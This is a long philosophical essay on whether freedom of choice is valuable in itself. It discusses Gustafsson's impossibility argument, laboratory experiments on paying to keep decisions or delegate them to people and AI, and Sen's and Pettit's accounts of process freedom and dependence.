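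Cote also describes a consistent way to score option sets, which multiplies how diverse the options are by how well they make the chooser responsible for the result. Every set with one option scores zero, and every added option raises the score, even if it is dominated. Counting the options and subtracting one does the same. {free} and {buy} then score 0, {buy, skip} scores 1 and {buy, skip, free} scores 2. This satisfies all the conditions except the one about dominated options, so someone who agrees with Hurka can state the intrinsic value of choice without contradiction. But they must then say that the employer has given the employee something good in itself by offering to pay her less.

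Many people would probably agree that she has more freedom. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, and a large majority ranked option sets by size when asked how much freedom each set offered. Gustafsson can accept that she has more freedom, because he denies only that the extra freedom is valuable in itself.

A different reply follows David Hume, who is usually read as holding that rationality cannot tell us what to want. On this view, someone who would rather pay for insurance than get it free is peculiar but not irrational, as long as their preferences are consistent. No option is then dominated, so the proof cannot start. Cote thinks this view suits liberals, who do not like telling people what they may want. But Gustafsson points out that a liberal who accepts it can no longer explain why the defective car adds nothing, since no rational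 requirement rules out preferring it.

### Can a good option spoil a choice?

Someone might instead reject harmlessness by holding that freedom of choice is valuable only when a rational person could take more than one of the options. Ruth has a real decision to make between buying insurance and skipping it. Once she can also get the free policy, she has nothing left to decide, so on this view her freedom of choice becomes less valuable. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed a ranking of freedom with this consequence. Cote objects that the new option makes her choice less interesting without making her less free.

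Gustafsson also objects that, on this view, offering people another good option can make them worse off overall, even if nothing is taken away. Suppose, for illustration, that cautious people value buying the insurance at 100 and skipping it at 20, and thrifty people value them the other way round. Everyone values the free policy at 101. Offering it improves everyone's best option by 1, but removes whatever was valuable about choosing between the other two. If that was worth more than 1, people are worse off overall. Gustafsson thinks this would be a strange thing for a liberal to believe. And since the gain could be 0.01 instead of 1, a liberal who wants to avoid this conclusion has to hold that the choice between buying and skipping was worth almost nothing, even though people feel strongly about it.

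Too many options can be confusing, but this isn't a simpler reason to reject harmlessness, because the proof needs only three options and most people can cope with that many.

### Having to do what one would have done anyway

Sen seems to reject parity. In an example that Gustafsson quotes, you decide to spend Sunday reading Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. Sen compares this with having to read *Cymbeline* and with having to read the memoirs of a matinee idol. He thinks you are less free in both cases than if you had chosen the book yourself, but that it would be absurd to call you equally unfree in both.

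Gustafsson replies that Sen is talking about something wider than freedom of choice, namely the freedom to lead the life one would choose. Cote makes a similar point about another of Sen's examples, which compares having to walk home normally with having to hop home on one leg. Someone who has to walk but would have walked anyway does so voluntarily, but still has no choice about it.

Carter and some other philosophers have a different reason to reject parity. They think a person's freedom also depends on how many actions others prevent. If a master leaves two slaves no choice about anything, but one is stronger and could have done more, the master prevents more of the stronger slave's actions, so on this view that slave is less free. Cote thinks this is a good reason to reject the view, because the stronger slave has lost more freedom but both now have equally little.

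Parity seems the hardest of the conditions to give up for someone defending the value of choice in particular. If {free} can be better than {buy}, it is better because of a value that people can have without choosing anything.

### Transitivity and the existence of the options

Rejecting transitivity seems implausible. We usually think that if Anna is at least as tall as Ben, and Ben is at least as tall as Carl, then Anna is at least as tall as Carl, and Gustafsson thinks "at least as good" works in the same way. Pattanaik and Xu suggest that transitivity might fail because the weight of different considerations may vary with a person's values and the norms of society, so that different comparisons use different weights. But the insurance example concerns one person in one society, and we can keep the weights fixed throughout the proof.

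Kramer doubts that sets with only one option exist, because anyone who can perform an action can also refrain from it. This objection matters little to the proof, since an option can also be something forced on a person. If a wall pushes Ruth across a room, being pushed is the only option in her set.

Narrowing the condition about rational diversity does not by itself help a defender of intrinsic value. The defender could also say, for example, that a choice has intrinsic value only if it is important or offers many options. But suppose that twenty important careers together offer better freedom of choice than having to take one of them. If there could be a twenty-first career that every rational person would prefer to all the others, the same steps lead to the same contradiction.

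It would help the defender if no such career could exist, and Berlin's point about conflicting goods suggests that perhaps none could. The defender could then say that only choices between such goods are good in themselves. The theorem does not refute this view, but the view has the awkward consequence that the dental patient's choice between pain and side effects would have no intrinsic value just because a better operation is possible, even if no dentist in the country can perform it.

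### Two things that "value of choice" can mean

Jones and Sugden had already proved a similar theorem in *Evaluating choice* (1982). They assumed that all situations with only one option are equally good as far as choice is concerned. They also assumed that adding an option improves a person's choice if and only if a reasonable person might prefer it to everything already available.

In their example, guards lock a prisoner in his cell every night. One night they leave the door open, but they will shoot him if he comes out. Nobody reasonable would prefer getting shot to staying in, so {stay, get shot} is no better than {stay}. But anyone would prefer staying in to getting shot, so {stay, get shot} is better than {get shot}. Therefore {stay} is better than {get shot}, although neither offers a choice.

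Gustafsson thinks believers in intrinsic value can answer this version fairly easily. The prisoner is much better off if he can stay in his cell, but that is because he will live, and a choice made under threat of death is a poor example of valuable freedom. They can therefore deny that his choice has improved. They cannot answer the insurance example in the same way, because rational people could decide either to buy insurance or to skip it.

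Jones and Sugden thought that people use the phrase "intrinsic value of choice" for two different things, but they did not conclude that choice has no intrinsic value. An option set can be valuable because it can satisfy many reasonable preferences, or because it requires the person to make a significant choice. Each condition seems right on its own because we switch between the two meanings without noticing.

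The insurance example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are two customers, one cautious and one thrifty. For each set of options, we can count how many customers would get something at least as good as whichever they prefer, buying or skipping. We can also give the set 1 point for significant choosing if a rational person could take more than one of its options, and 0 if not.

| Option set | Customers satisfied | Significant choosing |
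|---|---|---|
| {buy} | 1 | 0 |
| {free} | 2 | 0 |
| {buy, skip} | 2 | 1 |
| {buy, skip, free} | 2 | 0 |

Both ways of scoring are consistent. Counting satisfied customers violates parity, because the free policy suits both customers and the paid policy suits only one. Scoring significant choices violates harmlessness, because the free policy makes the decision trivial. Sugden later accepted this second result for a similar case, in which the larger set serves more preferences but leaves less room for significant choices. People would rather avoid the harder decision, but making it may develop valuable faculties. Gustafsson objects that this would make the choice valuable as a means to developing those faculties.

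His main answer to Jones and Sugden is that distinguishing the meanings does not help, because we can still ask about the overall intrinsic value of freedom of choice, which takes all the meanings into account. He thinks the five conditions should apply to this overall value, in which case the contradiction returns.

This answer is too quick. If we add the two columns, {buy} scores 1, {free} and {buy, skip, free} score 2, and {buy, skip} scores 3. These totals violate both parity and harmlessness, but they are not contradictory. If Jones and Sugden are right about why the conditions appeal to us, we have no particular reason to expect the total to satisfy all of them.

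But the diagnosis does not give believers in intrinsic value everything they wanted. {free} satisfies customers perfectly well without offering any choice, so satisfying customers is a strange candidate for the value of choosing. Significant choosing is a better candidate, but people can lose it when they get a new option that all of them want. Most people who say that freedom is good for its own sake probably mean that more freedom is better, at least when the extra options are worth having, rather than either of these.

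### What the theorem leaves alone

The theorem rules out any ranking of option sets that satisfies all five conditions, if cases like the insurance example exist. Gustafsson goes further and concludes that if freedom of choice is valuable, it is valuable only as a means. But it could also be valuable as part of something else, such as the autonomous life Raz describes. Raz cares about the options a person has over a whole life, so he does not need to say that {buy, skip} has a little intrinsic value that {buy} lacks.

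Demonstrative value does not obey the conditions either, and there is no reason why it should. If Ruth pays for insurance when she could have skipped it, her choice reflects how cautious she is. If a free policy is added to her options and she takes it, her choice reflects almost nothing about her, since anyone would have taken it. The new option has made her choice less expressive. Similarly, a man looking for an anniversary present may be a little disappointed to find one that every sensible husband would buy, because choosing it would reflect little about him.

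The theorem applies even less to symbolic value, which does not depend on the option set alone. If Tomas has to buy insurance, his option set is {buy} whether the law requires everyone to buy it or an official singles him out as too careless to decide. But he has much more reason to feel insulted if the official singles him out. Dominated options can matter symbolically too, as in the case of the official who takes the defective car off the market because he thinks Ruth is foolish enough to buy it.

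## Do people want to choose even when it gains them nothing?

If Ruth pays £5 to choose her own dinner, she may enjoy choosing, or she may just expect a better dinner. To separate these motives, an experiment must either make the dinner equally good whether or not she chooses it, or measure how much better her choice makes it and subtract that. Economists have tried both, mostly with small sums of money. They call what remains the "intrinsic" value of choosing, a loose use of the word that covers any reason to want a choice apart from the payoff, including pride and enjoyment.

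### Paying to keep a decision

The best-known attempt is by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They paired students in a laboratory and called one the principal and the other the agent. One of the two would pick a project and decide how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success likelier. The principal could keep this decision or let the agent make it, and the researchers worked out what keeping it was worth to her in several steps:

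1. The principal says which project and how much effort she will choose if she keeps the decision. This gives her a gamble with known prizes and a known chance of success.
2. She also states the least effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent's effort reaches this minimum, the agent decides, and otherwise she does. The agent doesn't know her minimum, so she does best to state the point at which she really stops caring who decides.
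3. Her minimum therefore defines a second gamble, which she treats as exactly as good as keeping the decision.
4. Later, she sees both gambles again as plain lotteries, with the same prizes and chances but nothing to decide. For each, she states the sure sum of money she would accept instead.
5. If the second gamble is worth more to her than the first, the difference is what she was willing to give up to keep the decision.

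Suppose Ruth can make a decision herself, with a 50% chance of success, or hand it to an agent. Whoever decides, success pays her £20 and failure pays her £10, after costs. If she cared only about money, she would hand over to any agent with a better than 50% chance of success, but she demands 75%. If she is neutral about risk, the gamble is worth £15 when she decides and £17.50 when an agent with a 75% chance decides, so she values keeping the decision at £2.50. That is about 17% of the £15, roughly the average in the experiment.

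Distrust of the agent cannot easily explain this result, because an agent who fell short of the minimum never got to decide. But people may demand too much for reasons other than a liking for decisions, and the method does not separate these reasons. Someone who sets a high minimum because she is used to haggling would get the same score as someone who loves being in charge. The decision also affected what the agent earned, so some principals may have wanted power over another person more than control of their own affairs.

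In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler removed the conflict between the two people. Participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's answer to a different one. The researchers had separately asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Given these beliefs, people who only wanted money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8–15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

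Details in a 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues, with 108 participants, make the preference look weaker. The 86 people who saw their own probability estimates while betting chose themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with the 56.3% their beliefs implied. Only the other 22, who never estimated probabilities, chose themselves 64.9% of the time. With such a small group this difference could be chance, but people may also give up less money when they can see that they are giving it up. On the stricter of two scoring methods, 45 of 69 participants showed no premium for control, 18 paid for it and 6 paid to avoid it.

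Participants in this experiment also made a choice whichever way they bet. Betting on themselves made their earnings depend on their own performance. People might like that because they are proud of their abilities, or because a quiz is more exciting with money on it, even if they have no particular wish to make decisions.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people also want control when things may go badly, since they might then prefer someone else to take the blame. It analysed results from 50 people who chose between pairs of shapes, hoping to win £10 in some rounds and to avoid losing £10 in others. The shapes followed no pattern, so participants were right half the time. After seeing a computer algorithm's success rate and fee, they could then let it choose for them. Delegating had the higher expected payoff in half of the rounds.

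| | Rounds with gains | Rounds with losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which people delegated | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| Kept the decision when delegating was better | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| Delegated when keeping the decision was better | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Average price of control per round | £3.15 | £4.18 |
| The same, allowing for overconfidence | £2.50 | £3.53 |

Participants thought they picked the right shape about 57% of the time, so overconfidence explains only part of the price they paid for control. On average, they also estimated fairly accurately how often they delegated wisely. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that people knowingly paid to keep control.

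However, the allowance for overconfidence may be too small. It uses a single estimate from each person, but people saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who thought she was right 57% of the time overall could still have had a strong hunch about one pair and kept that decision for herself. She would not have learned that her hunches were worthless, because nobody saw the results of these rounds until the end.

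### Some people pay not to choose

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, avoid most of these problems by offering participants a choice that gains them nothing. Each participant first made ten decisions between two lotteries. One lottery stayed the same, while the researchers adjusted the top prize in the other until they found the amount at which the participant liked both equally. The participant could then choose between those two lotteries or let an anonymous stranger choose. Choosing sometimes cost money and sometimes came with a bonus.

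Someone who likes two lotteries equally should never pay to choose between them. Yet in two online experiments with 1,422 people, 53.8% were willing to pay, and on average participants would give up 5% of the lottery's value. The lotteries seem to have been equally attractive, since among 743 people who ended up choosing, 49.3% took the first and 50.7% the second.

People differed widely. While 19.1% would pay nothing either way, 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, giving up an average of 9% of the lottery's value. The median participant would pay 12 points to choose, less than 1% of the lottery's value. Even the average of 67 points was worth less than seven pence. When Freundt and colleagues raised the stakes for about 120 Swiss students, students would on average still pay to choose, but the median student would pay nothing. With a choice as important as a career, people might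 pay much more to decide, or their fear of choosing wrong might grow faster than their wish to decide.

Freundt and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which some people let a random device choose between lotteries for them, even when this cost them money. They admit that in their own experiment they cannot distinguish disliking choice from liking randomness, or liking choice from disliking randomness.

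Surveys about public services rarely separate the wish to choose from the wish for a better service. Parents who say they want a choice of school probably expect to pick a better one. Bhattacharya notes that few researchers have studied whether people value such choice apart from its results, and suggests asking how strongly people want it for its own sake and which of their other wishes conflict with it.

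People may also change their minds about wanting to choose when the choice becomes real. In *Decision Making During Serious Illness* (1992), Degner and Sloan report that 64% of the members of the public they surveyed thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they had cancer, but 59% of newly diagnosed patients wanted their doctors to decide. The patients may have wanted this because they thought doctors would decide better, not because they disliked choosing. Still, governments that ask healthy people how much choice patients want may get the wrong answer.

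### Is it the choosing, or other people's interference?

A person who refuses to delegate may want to decide, or may not want anybody else to. If people only liked deciding, they should care little what decides in their place. To test this, Freundt and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which participants could delegate to a coin toss instead of a stranger. The average amount participants would pay to choose fell by half, although 46.7% would still pay something. So a good part of the preference seems to be a reluctance to let another person decide.

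Other experiments also suggest that interference matters. *Freedom, Power and Interference*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, concludes that people value decision rights mainly because they do not want others to affect their outcomes. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites this result but proposes that people want authorship, which would explain why they keep control even at a material cost. In *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, people who valued decision rights more tended to care more about self-determination and, when they could lose money, about others not interfering.

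The thesis found that aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. This is only weak evidence against Scanlon's and Shiffrin's explanations of why paternalism is insulting. Unlike a mother who picks her teenage son's clothes, a stranger who picks a lottery because an experimenter asked him to has not judged anyone incompetent, so there is not much to resent.

### When an AI would decide better

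The advisors in Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experiment were algorithms, so people might have kept decisions for themselves because they disliked machines. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, tested this by offering the same participants both an AI and a human to delegate to, in one experiment about hiring and another about forecasting. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, much as Freundt and colleagues' participants minded less when a choice was made by a coin than by a stranger.

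People may also keep a decision for themselves because they underestimate the AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to delegate when they believed the AI would be right. As they learned more about its accuracy, they adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as probability theory requires. Telling people that an AI is better may therefore not fully convince them, and some of the apparent preference for control in other experiments could be remaining doubt about the AI's accuracy.

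Many people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can overrule it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, found that between 45% and 86% of participants let an algorithm set their prices, and that significantly more did so when they could override it. This alone does not show that they valued control for its own sake, because an override is useful if the algorithm makes a mistake. *Don't patronize me!* describes a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could have some small effect on the result. This is harder to explain as a wish to correct mistakes, because a small adjustment gives little protection against a bad prediction.

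*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. They mostly chose a partner whose behaviour they could adjust, and this preference held after the researchers controlled for their scores with each partner. But players also judged the adjustable partner more predictable and more effective, so they may have chosen it because they expected it to help.

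The reasons people give are mixed too. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), negotiators tended to prefer an AI advisor to an AI delegate that negotiated for them, although this preference did not match their performance with each. Those who preferred the advisor said they liked staying in control, while those who chose the delegate said they liked having less to think about. Some rejected AI altogether because they did not trust it, which is a worry about results.

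Not all researchers find this reluctance. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which most people were willing from the start to let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them, as long as it picked the one with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer would delegate to an algorithm designed to predict what they would choose. This is odd if people only want their own preferences satisfied, since the second algorithm was the one meant to do that. Perhaps they saw the first as doing a calculation and the second as speaking for them, or perhaps they just doubted that the second could predict their choices.

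Sometimes people want to keep the activity itself. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling were less willing to hand tasks to AI. Someone who loves cooking might let an AI pick the recipe but refuse to let a robot make the dinner.

### Being wanted and being valuable

Choosing may feel good in itself. In a small brain-imaging study, *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011), Leotti and Delgado showed people one symbol when they were about to choose between two options and another when the computer would choose for them. The average winnings were the same either way. People liked the first symbol better, and it produced more activity in the striatum, a part of the brain that helps process rewards. But the striatum also responds when people expect to win, so the scans cannot show whether participants looked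 forward to choosing or thought they would win more by choosing.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may come to experience choice itself as rewarding because, in ordinary life, choosing for themselves often gets them things that suit them better. They would then go on paying to choose in a laboratory, even where it gains them nothing.

The same habit could explain why many people feel that Ruth has something Tomas lacks, even though their jobs are equally good. This would make the feeling weaker evidence that freedom of choice is good for its own sake, but it would not show that the feeling is mistaken. People probably value friendship partly because friends have been useful to them, but few conclude that friendship is valuable only because it is useful.

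Whether wanting a choice makes it valuable depends on what makes a life go well. Bhattacharya explains that on desire theories of welfare, people are better off when they get what they want, so wanting to choose gives choosing some value. On this view, Freundt and colleagues' figures would make choosing good for about 54% of people and bad for 27%. But philosophers who think freedom of choice is intrinsically good usually mean that it is good for everyone, so they cannot rely on the people who want to choose without explaining what is wrong with the preference of those who don't.

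Some desire theories count only what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. These theories would exclude a wish to choose that comes from overconfidence, but might include one that persists when people know what they give up by choosing. If welfare consists in pleasure instead, the value of choosing depends on how much people enjoy it. On either view, a government that took a choice away could make people worse off even if it gave them exactly what they would have chosen.

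Almost all these experiments also compare making a choice with handing it over, but people can only hand over a choice they already have. The 27% who paid a stranger to choose for them still chose who would decide, and some of them might have been angry if the experimenter had brought in the stranger without asking. Tomas had no say in whether the labour office would decide for him. To find out what he lost, researchers would need to ask how much people would pay for a choice they were free to give away.

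## Does it matter how an outcome comes about, as well as which outcomes are open?

The labour office gave Tomas the job he would have chosen, so anyone who looks only at his job will find nothing wrong. Sen thinks this view leaves out two things: the other lives Tomas could have led, and how he came to lead this one. Sen's capability approach is mainly about the first.

Functionings are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, moving about freely or taking part in community life. A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings open to them, so it is an option set in which each option is a whole way of living. Combinations matter because people often can't have everything at once. A poor family may be able to eat well or live in a dry house, but not both.

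Sen offers this as an alternative to judging people's advantages by their income, possessions or happiness. Identical bicycles give two people very different abilities to get around if one of them is disabled. If the disabled person has come to terms with this and is quite cheerful, a measure of happiness would miss the problem. National income can also mislead. In the figures Sen used in 1987, South Africa produced $2,340 per head and Sri Lanka $360, but life expectancy was 54 in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Life expectancy measures what people achieve, but Sen thinks we can also learn a good deal about their freedom from it, because almost everyone who can live longer does.

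Some critics, including the political philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen, prefer to judge people's advantages by what they achieve rather than what they could achieve, because they think a life consists of what happens in it. Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, replies that a person's capability set already includes the combination they end up with, so anyone who cares only about achievements can look at that one alone. This shows that the capability approach loses no information about achievements, but it doesn't show that the unchosen options matter.

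Sen argues that the options open to people matter as well as what they achieve, using cases like fasting and starving and an argument about what a society owes its members. Suppose one man has no access to health care, and another has free care but makes an informed decision not to use it. They may be equally ill, but the first has a much stronger claim to help from society. Sen limits this argument to responsible adults. He also accepts that achievements can be the better evidence when people doubt that a capability is real. If the law lets women own land but hardly any women in a district do, it would be rash to assume that the others all prefer not to.

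### Kim stays at home

Sen distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is a person's ability to achieve what they value, and the process aspect is how things come about, including who decides and whether others interfere. In his example, Kim decides to stay at home. In scenario A, he stays there. In scenario B, thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter. In scenario C, the thugs order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him severely if he leaves.

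Scenario B damages both aspects, since Kim can neither do what he wants nor decide for himself. Scenario C clearly damages the process aspect, but its effect on his opportunities is less obvious because he spends the day as he planned. On a narrow view, he has lost no opportunity. Sen prefers a broader view, on which Kim has lost the opportunity to go for a walk, to change his mind, and to stay at home by his own choice, though he has still lost far less than in Scenario B.

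An earlier version of the example, in Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), shows the contrast more clearly. A woman called Natasha wants to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to go out, they mainly violate the process aspect of her freedom. If they force her to stay in and polish other people's shoes, they also take away a substantial opportunity.

On the broad view, the opportunities Kim loses include the opportunity to choose freely, which sounds like a matter of process. Sen argues that even a full list of opportunities wouldn't make the process aspect unnecessary, because some facts about process concern fairness between people. Women tend to live longer than men who get the same medical care. If we cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long, we could argue for treating men's illnesses more thoroughly than women's, which Sen thinks would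 be plainly unfair. Similarly, a court that sentences someone without a proper trial wrongs them, even if a fair trial would have ended in the same sentence.

Sen also doesn't think process is enough by itself. Robert Nozick held that rights give people control over certain decisions, without guaranteeing any particular result. Sen objects that a non-smoker wants a particular result, that nobody blows smoke in her face. A government might begin by banning smoking when others object. If that doesn't work, it might ban smoking in other people's presence, and then in all public places. These rules govern what people may do, but the government can tell which one it needs only by checking whether non-smokers still breathe smoke.

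### Three ways to become a teacher

Kim knows what he wants, and the thugs do not try to change it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, uses a longer-lasting choice to show what else can go wrong. Jill has just graduated and has become a teacher. We might judge her position by her salary and working conditions until we learn how she came to choose the job. Foster describes three possibilities:

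- Her society thinks most occupations are unsuitable for women, and removed them from her options before she chose. One of them was civil engineering, which she would have preferred. Foster calls this agenda manipulation.
- A local chieftain put pressure on her to follow his preferences (preference manipulation).
- A government official made the choice for her (choice manipulation), as the labour office did for Tomas.

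Each of these would probably give Jill a different job from the one she would have chosen freely. Foster thinks that even if the job were the same, we might reasonably judge the outcome differently.

Opening engineering to women would help a Jill who wants to be an engineer, but not one whom the chieftain has persuaded that she wants to teach. Her case is also the hardest to detect, because a list of the jobs open to her would have nothing missing, and she might say she was happy with her choice. It is hard even to say exactly what is wrong, because parents, teachers and friends influence everybody's preferences. Raz's requirement that people be independent of manipulation faces the same difficulty.

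Agenda manipulation also shows that the two aspects of freedom, opportunity and process, can vary separately. If there were no engineering jobs because nobody was building anything, Jill would lose the same opportunity as she does when her society keeps women out of engineering. But nobody would have interfered with her choice, so she would have no complaint about the process.

### The same chair, the same book

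In Sen's terms, a culmination outcome is a result considered apart from how it came about. A comprehensive outcome also includes the actions that led to the result, the people who took them and the procedures they used. For example, a guest at a party may be delighted if somebody gives her the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to run for it before the others get there. She would end up in the chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same.

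This allows people to care about process while still judging actions by their results. It also explains why two people may want the same result and still refuse to do what would bring it about. In an example from *The Idea of Justice*, Prude hates a supposedly pornographic book and Lewd would love to read it. Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more than the book, so both prefer that Prude reads it. They could sign a contract requiring this, but somebody might have to watch Prude to check that he was not just turning the pages. Either might also think that what the other reads is none of his business, and so reject the contract even though he wants the result.

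Sen's 1987 lecture expresses this idea in symbols, using x/S for doing x when one could have done anything in the set S. If S shrinks to a set T, a person who still does x is doing x/T, which may be worth less to them. The loss of options may even lead them to choose something else. Sen might pick *The Times* from all the newspapers on sale, but if the government banned reading any other paper, he might read a different one, or none at all.

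This breaks a standard rule of rational choice, under which someone who picks an option from a large set should also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Sen can avoid breaking the rule by treating *The Times* under censorship as a different option from *The Times* in a free country. But he points out that no choice could then break the rule, because no option would ever appear in two sets. Gustafsson prevents this by stipulating that descriptions of options must leave out the alternatives, but this also leaves out what bothers the newspaper reader. A reasonable compromise might be to include only differences that people have some reason to care about. A ban on rival papers would count, but the loss of one of forty gardening magazines probably would not.

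### A helper who does what one would have done

Sen also distinguishes two kinds of control. Procedural control, which *The Idea of Justice* calls direct control, means making the decisions oneself. Effective power means that things go as one would choose, whoever makes the decisions. Suppose a doctor knows that her unconscious patient rejects medicines developed through cruel experiments on animals. She thinks such a medicine would do him good, but she does not give it to him. He has no procedural control, but Sen thinks the doctor has respected his freedom, because his preference determined what happened. Giving him the medicine might have done more for his well-being but less for his freedom.

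In *Capability and Freedom*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argues that effective power requires a person's preference to be decisive. This means that they get what they prefer because they prefer it, and would have got something else if they had preferred that. If getting what one prefers were enough, prisoners could make themselves free just by learning to like prison.

Suppose Ruth wants fish for dinner, and fish arrives.

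| Who orders, and why | Ruth's effective power over her dinner | Ruth's procedural control |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, because she wants fish | Yes | Yes |
| Tomas, because he knows she wants fish | Yes | No |
| Tomas, because he always orders fish | No | No |

Every row has the same culmination outcome but a different comprehensive outcome. So on the narrow view of opportunity, Ruth loses nothing if a helper does exactly what she would have done. Whether she keeps her effective power depends on why the helper does it.

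Whether it matters who orders also depends on what Ruth would have chosen. If she just wants a good dinner, Tomas can give her everything she wants by ordering the fish. But if she also wants to order for herself, then when he orders the fish she has effective power over the culmination outcome, which is the dinner she gets, but not over the comprehensive outcome, which includes who ordered it. A helper who wanted to do everything as Ruth would choose would sometimes have to let her order for herself.

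This problem doesn't arise for the unconscious patient, since he cannot currently decide anything. The example therefore supports the claim that people can be free without procedural control, but it does not show that they lose nothing when someone takes that control from them.

### Freedom or benefit?

Cohen thought Sen was calling too many good things freedom. Goods such as food and medicine do things for people, which may in turn make them happier. Cohen called this middle stage, between having goods and being happy, "midfare". Some midfare, such as being able to travel, involves freedom, but much of it does not. For example, a vaccine protects a baby who is unable to choose anything. According to Pettit, Cohen accused Sen of using "capability" for all midfare in some places and only for freedom in others. Cohen also said this gave Sen an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people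 have to be active to do well.

Sen replied that he never intended any athleticism. Being free to live as one likes can depend heavily on what other people do. Police who keep the streets safe serve the liberty of someone who does not want to be mugged, even though that person does nothing. This answers the charge of athleticism, but it does not cover the baby's case. The baby has no preferences about vaccines for anyone to follow, so Cohen seems right that some important benefits are not freedoms.

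The political philosopher Susan Okin similarly objected that calling good health or nourishment a "freedom" stretches the word. Sen answers that being well nourished is a functioning, and that only the opportunity to be well nourished is a freedom. Gandhi still had that opportunity when he fasted in protest against British rule. Sen's reply works for adults who can decide whether to eat, which is the kind of case he has in mind.

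Cohen raised another objection in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), his review of one of Sen's books. As Pettit reports it, Cohen accused Sen of finding freedom in cases where people just happen to get what they want. Suppose a town council drains a marsh and ends an epidemic. Sen would say that the residents exercised effective power together if the council acted because they wanted to get rid of the disease. If it drained the marsh to build a racecourse, the residents were merely lucky.

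Pettit thinks policing is a case of effective power, because citizens would force the police to change if the police stopped doing what citizens generally want. But citizens have this power as a group. If Ruth were the only resident who liked the marsh, the council would drain it anyway. She gets her wish about the epidemic because she agrees with her neighbours, and by Pettit's own test that is not enough to make her preference decisive. Pettit partly allows for this when he says such arrangements may only approximate freedom, in a modest and collective form.

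In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen accepts that getting what one wants through luck involves no control or power, but he still finds some freedom in it. Someone whose religion happens to be the one the state enforces can live as he likes, while a heretic cannot. Sen thinks the believer has "a freedom of some importance", even though he has no real freedom of choice. But the believer is in much the same position as Kim when the thugs order him to stay at home. Although he may be much better off than the heretic, it seems clearer to call this good fortune than freedom, as Cohen would.

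### Living on someone's goodwill

Pettit defends Sen against Cohen but thinks Sen's account needs a further condition. He imagines a ruler with a huge oil income who decides on a whim to help his poor subjects. The ruler pays for food, excellent teachers, cheap helicopter travel and treatment in the best foreign hospitals, and he doesn't mind if people decline any of it. His subjects can live well, and their preferences determine what they get, but he can stop whenever he likes. Pettit concludes that they have good prospects without real capabilities, because their power to get what they want depends on his favour.

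Pettit then supposes that they can improve their prospects by flattering the ruler and his family. It may be better to flatter him than to starve, but Pettit finds it repellent that people should have to live like this.

Pettit objects to people's dependence on the ruler, which can remain even when his help is reliable. Suppose he is 99% likely to continue the help next year, while a democratic country guarantees the same help by law, with a 5% chance that parliament will repeal it. The ruler's subjects are then more secure, but they still have to stay on good terms with one man who owes them nothing. Pettit's objection therefore has more in common with Darwall's concern for people's authority over their own lives than with any worry about how things will turn out.

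Sen agrees that such dependence matters. A slave remains a slave, he says, even if the slave's choices never conflict with the master's will. But he does not think independence can replace capability, and he gives three cases of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help:

| Who helps her | Can she go out when she wants? | Is she free on Pettit's view, as Sen describes it? |
|---|---|---|
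| Nobody | No | No |
| A social security system, or volunteers | Yes | No |
| Well-paid servants who have to obey her | Yes | Yes |

Sen argues that Pettit's view treats the woman with volunteers like the woman whom nobody helps, and so cannot explain how social support makes disabled people freer. He thinks this would be a huge gap in a theory of justice. His own approach has the opposite limitation, since it treats the woman with volunteers much like the woman with servants. He wants to keep both ideas of freedom, and thinks they conflict only if one insists that freedom is a single thing.

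The table is a little unfair to Pettit, because it puts volunteers and social security in the same row. Volunteers, like the ruler, can stop when they lose interest. But an office with a legal duty to send a helper is not doing the woman a favour, so Pettit could say that she is free if she relies on it, or at least much freer. He also accepts that the ruler's subjects are far better off than before, but denies that the improvement gives them freedom. This seems too strict for the woman with volunteers, because she can go to the cinema tonight only with their help.

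### Is freedom worth only as much as the options?

In 1996, Carter criticised Sen for not separating freedom clearly enough from the value of the things people are free to do, which is the opposite of Cohen's worry. According to Pettit, Sen replied that how good it is to be free to choose between two things depends on how one values them. In *Rationality and Freedom*, Sen (2002) makes the more general claim that nobody can assess freedom independently of a person's reasoned preferences and valuations.

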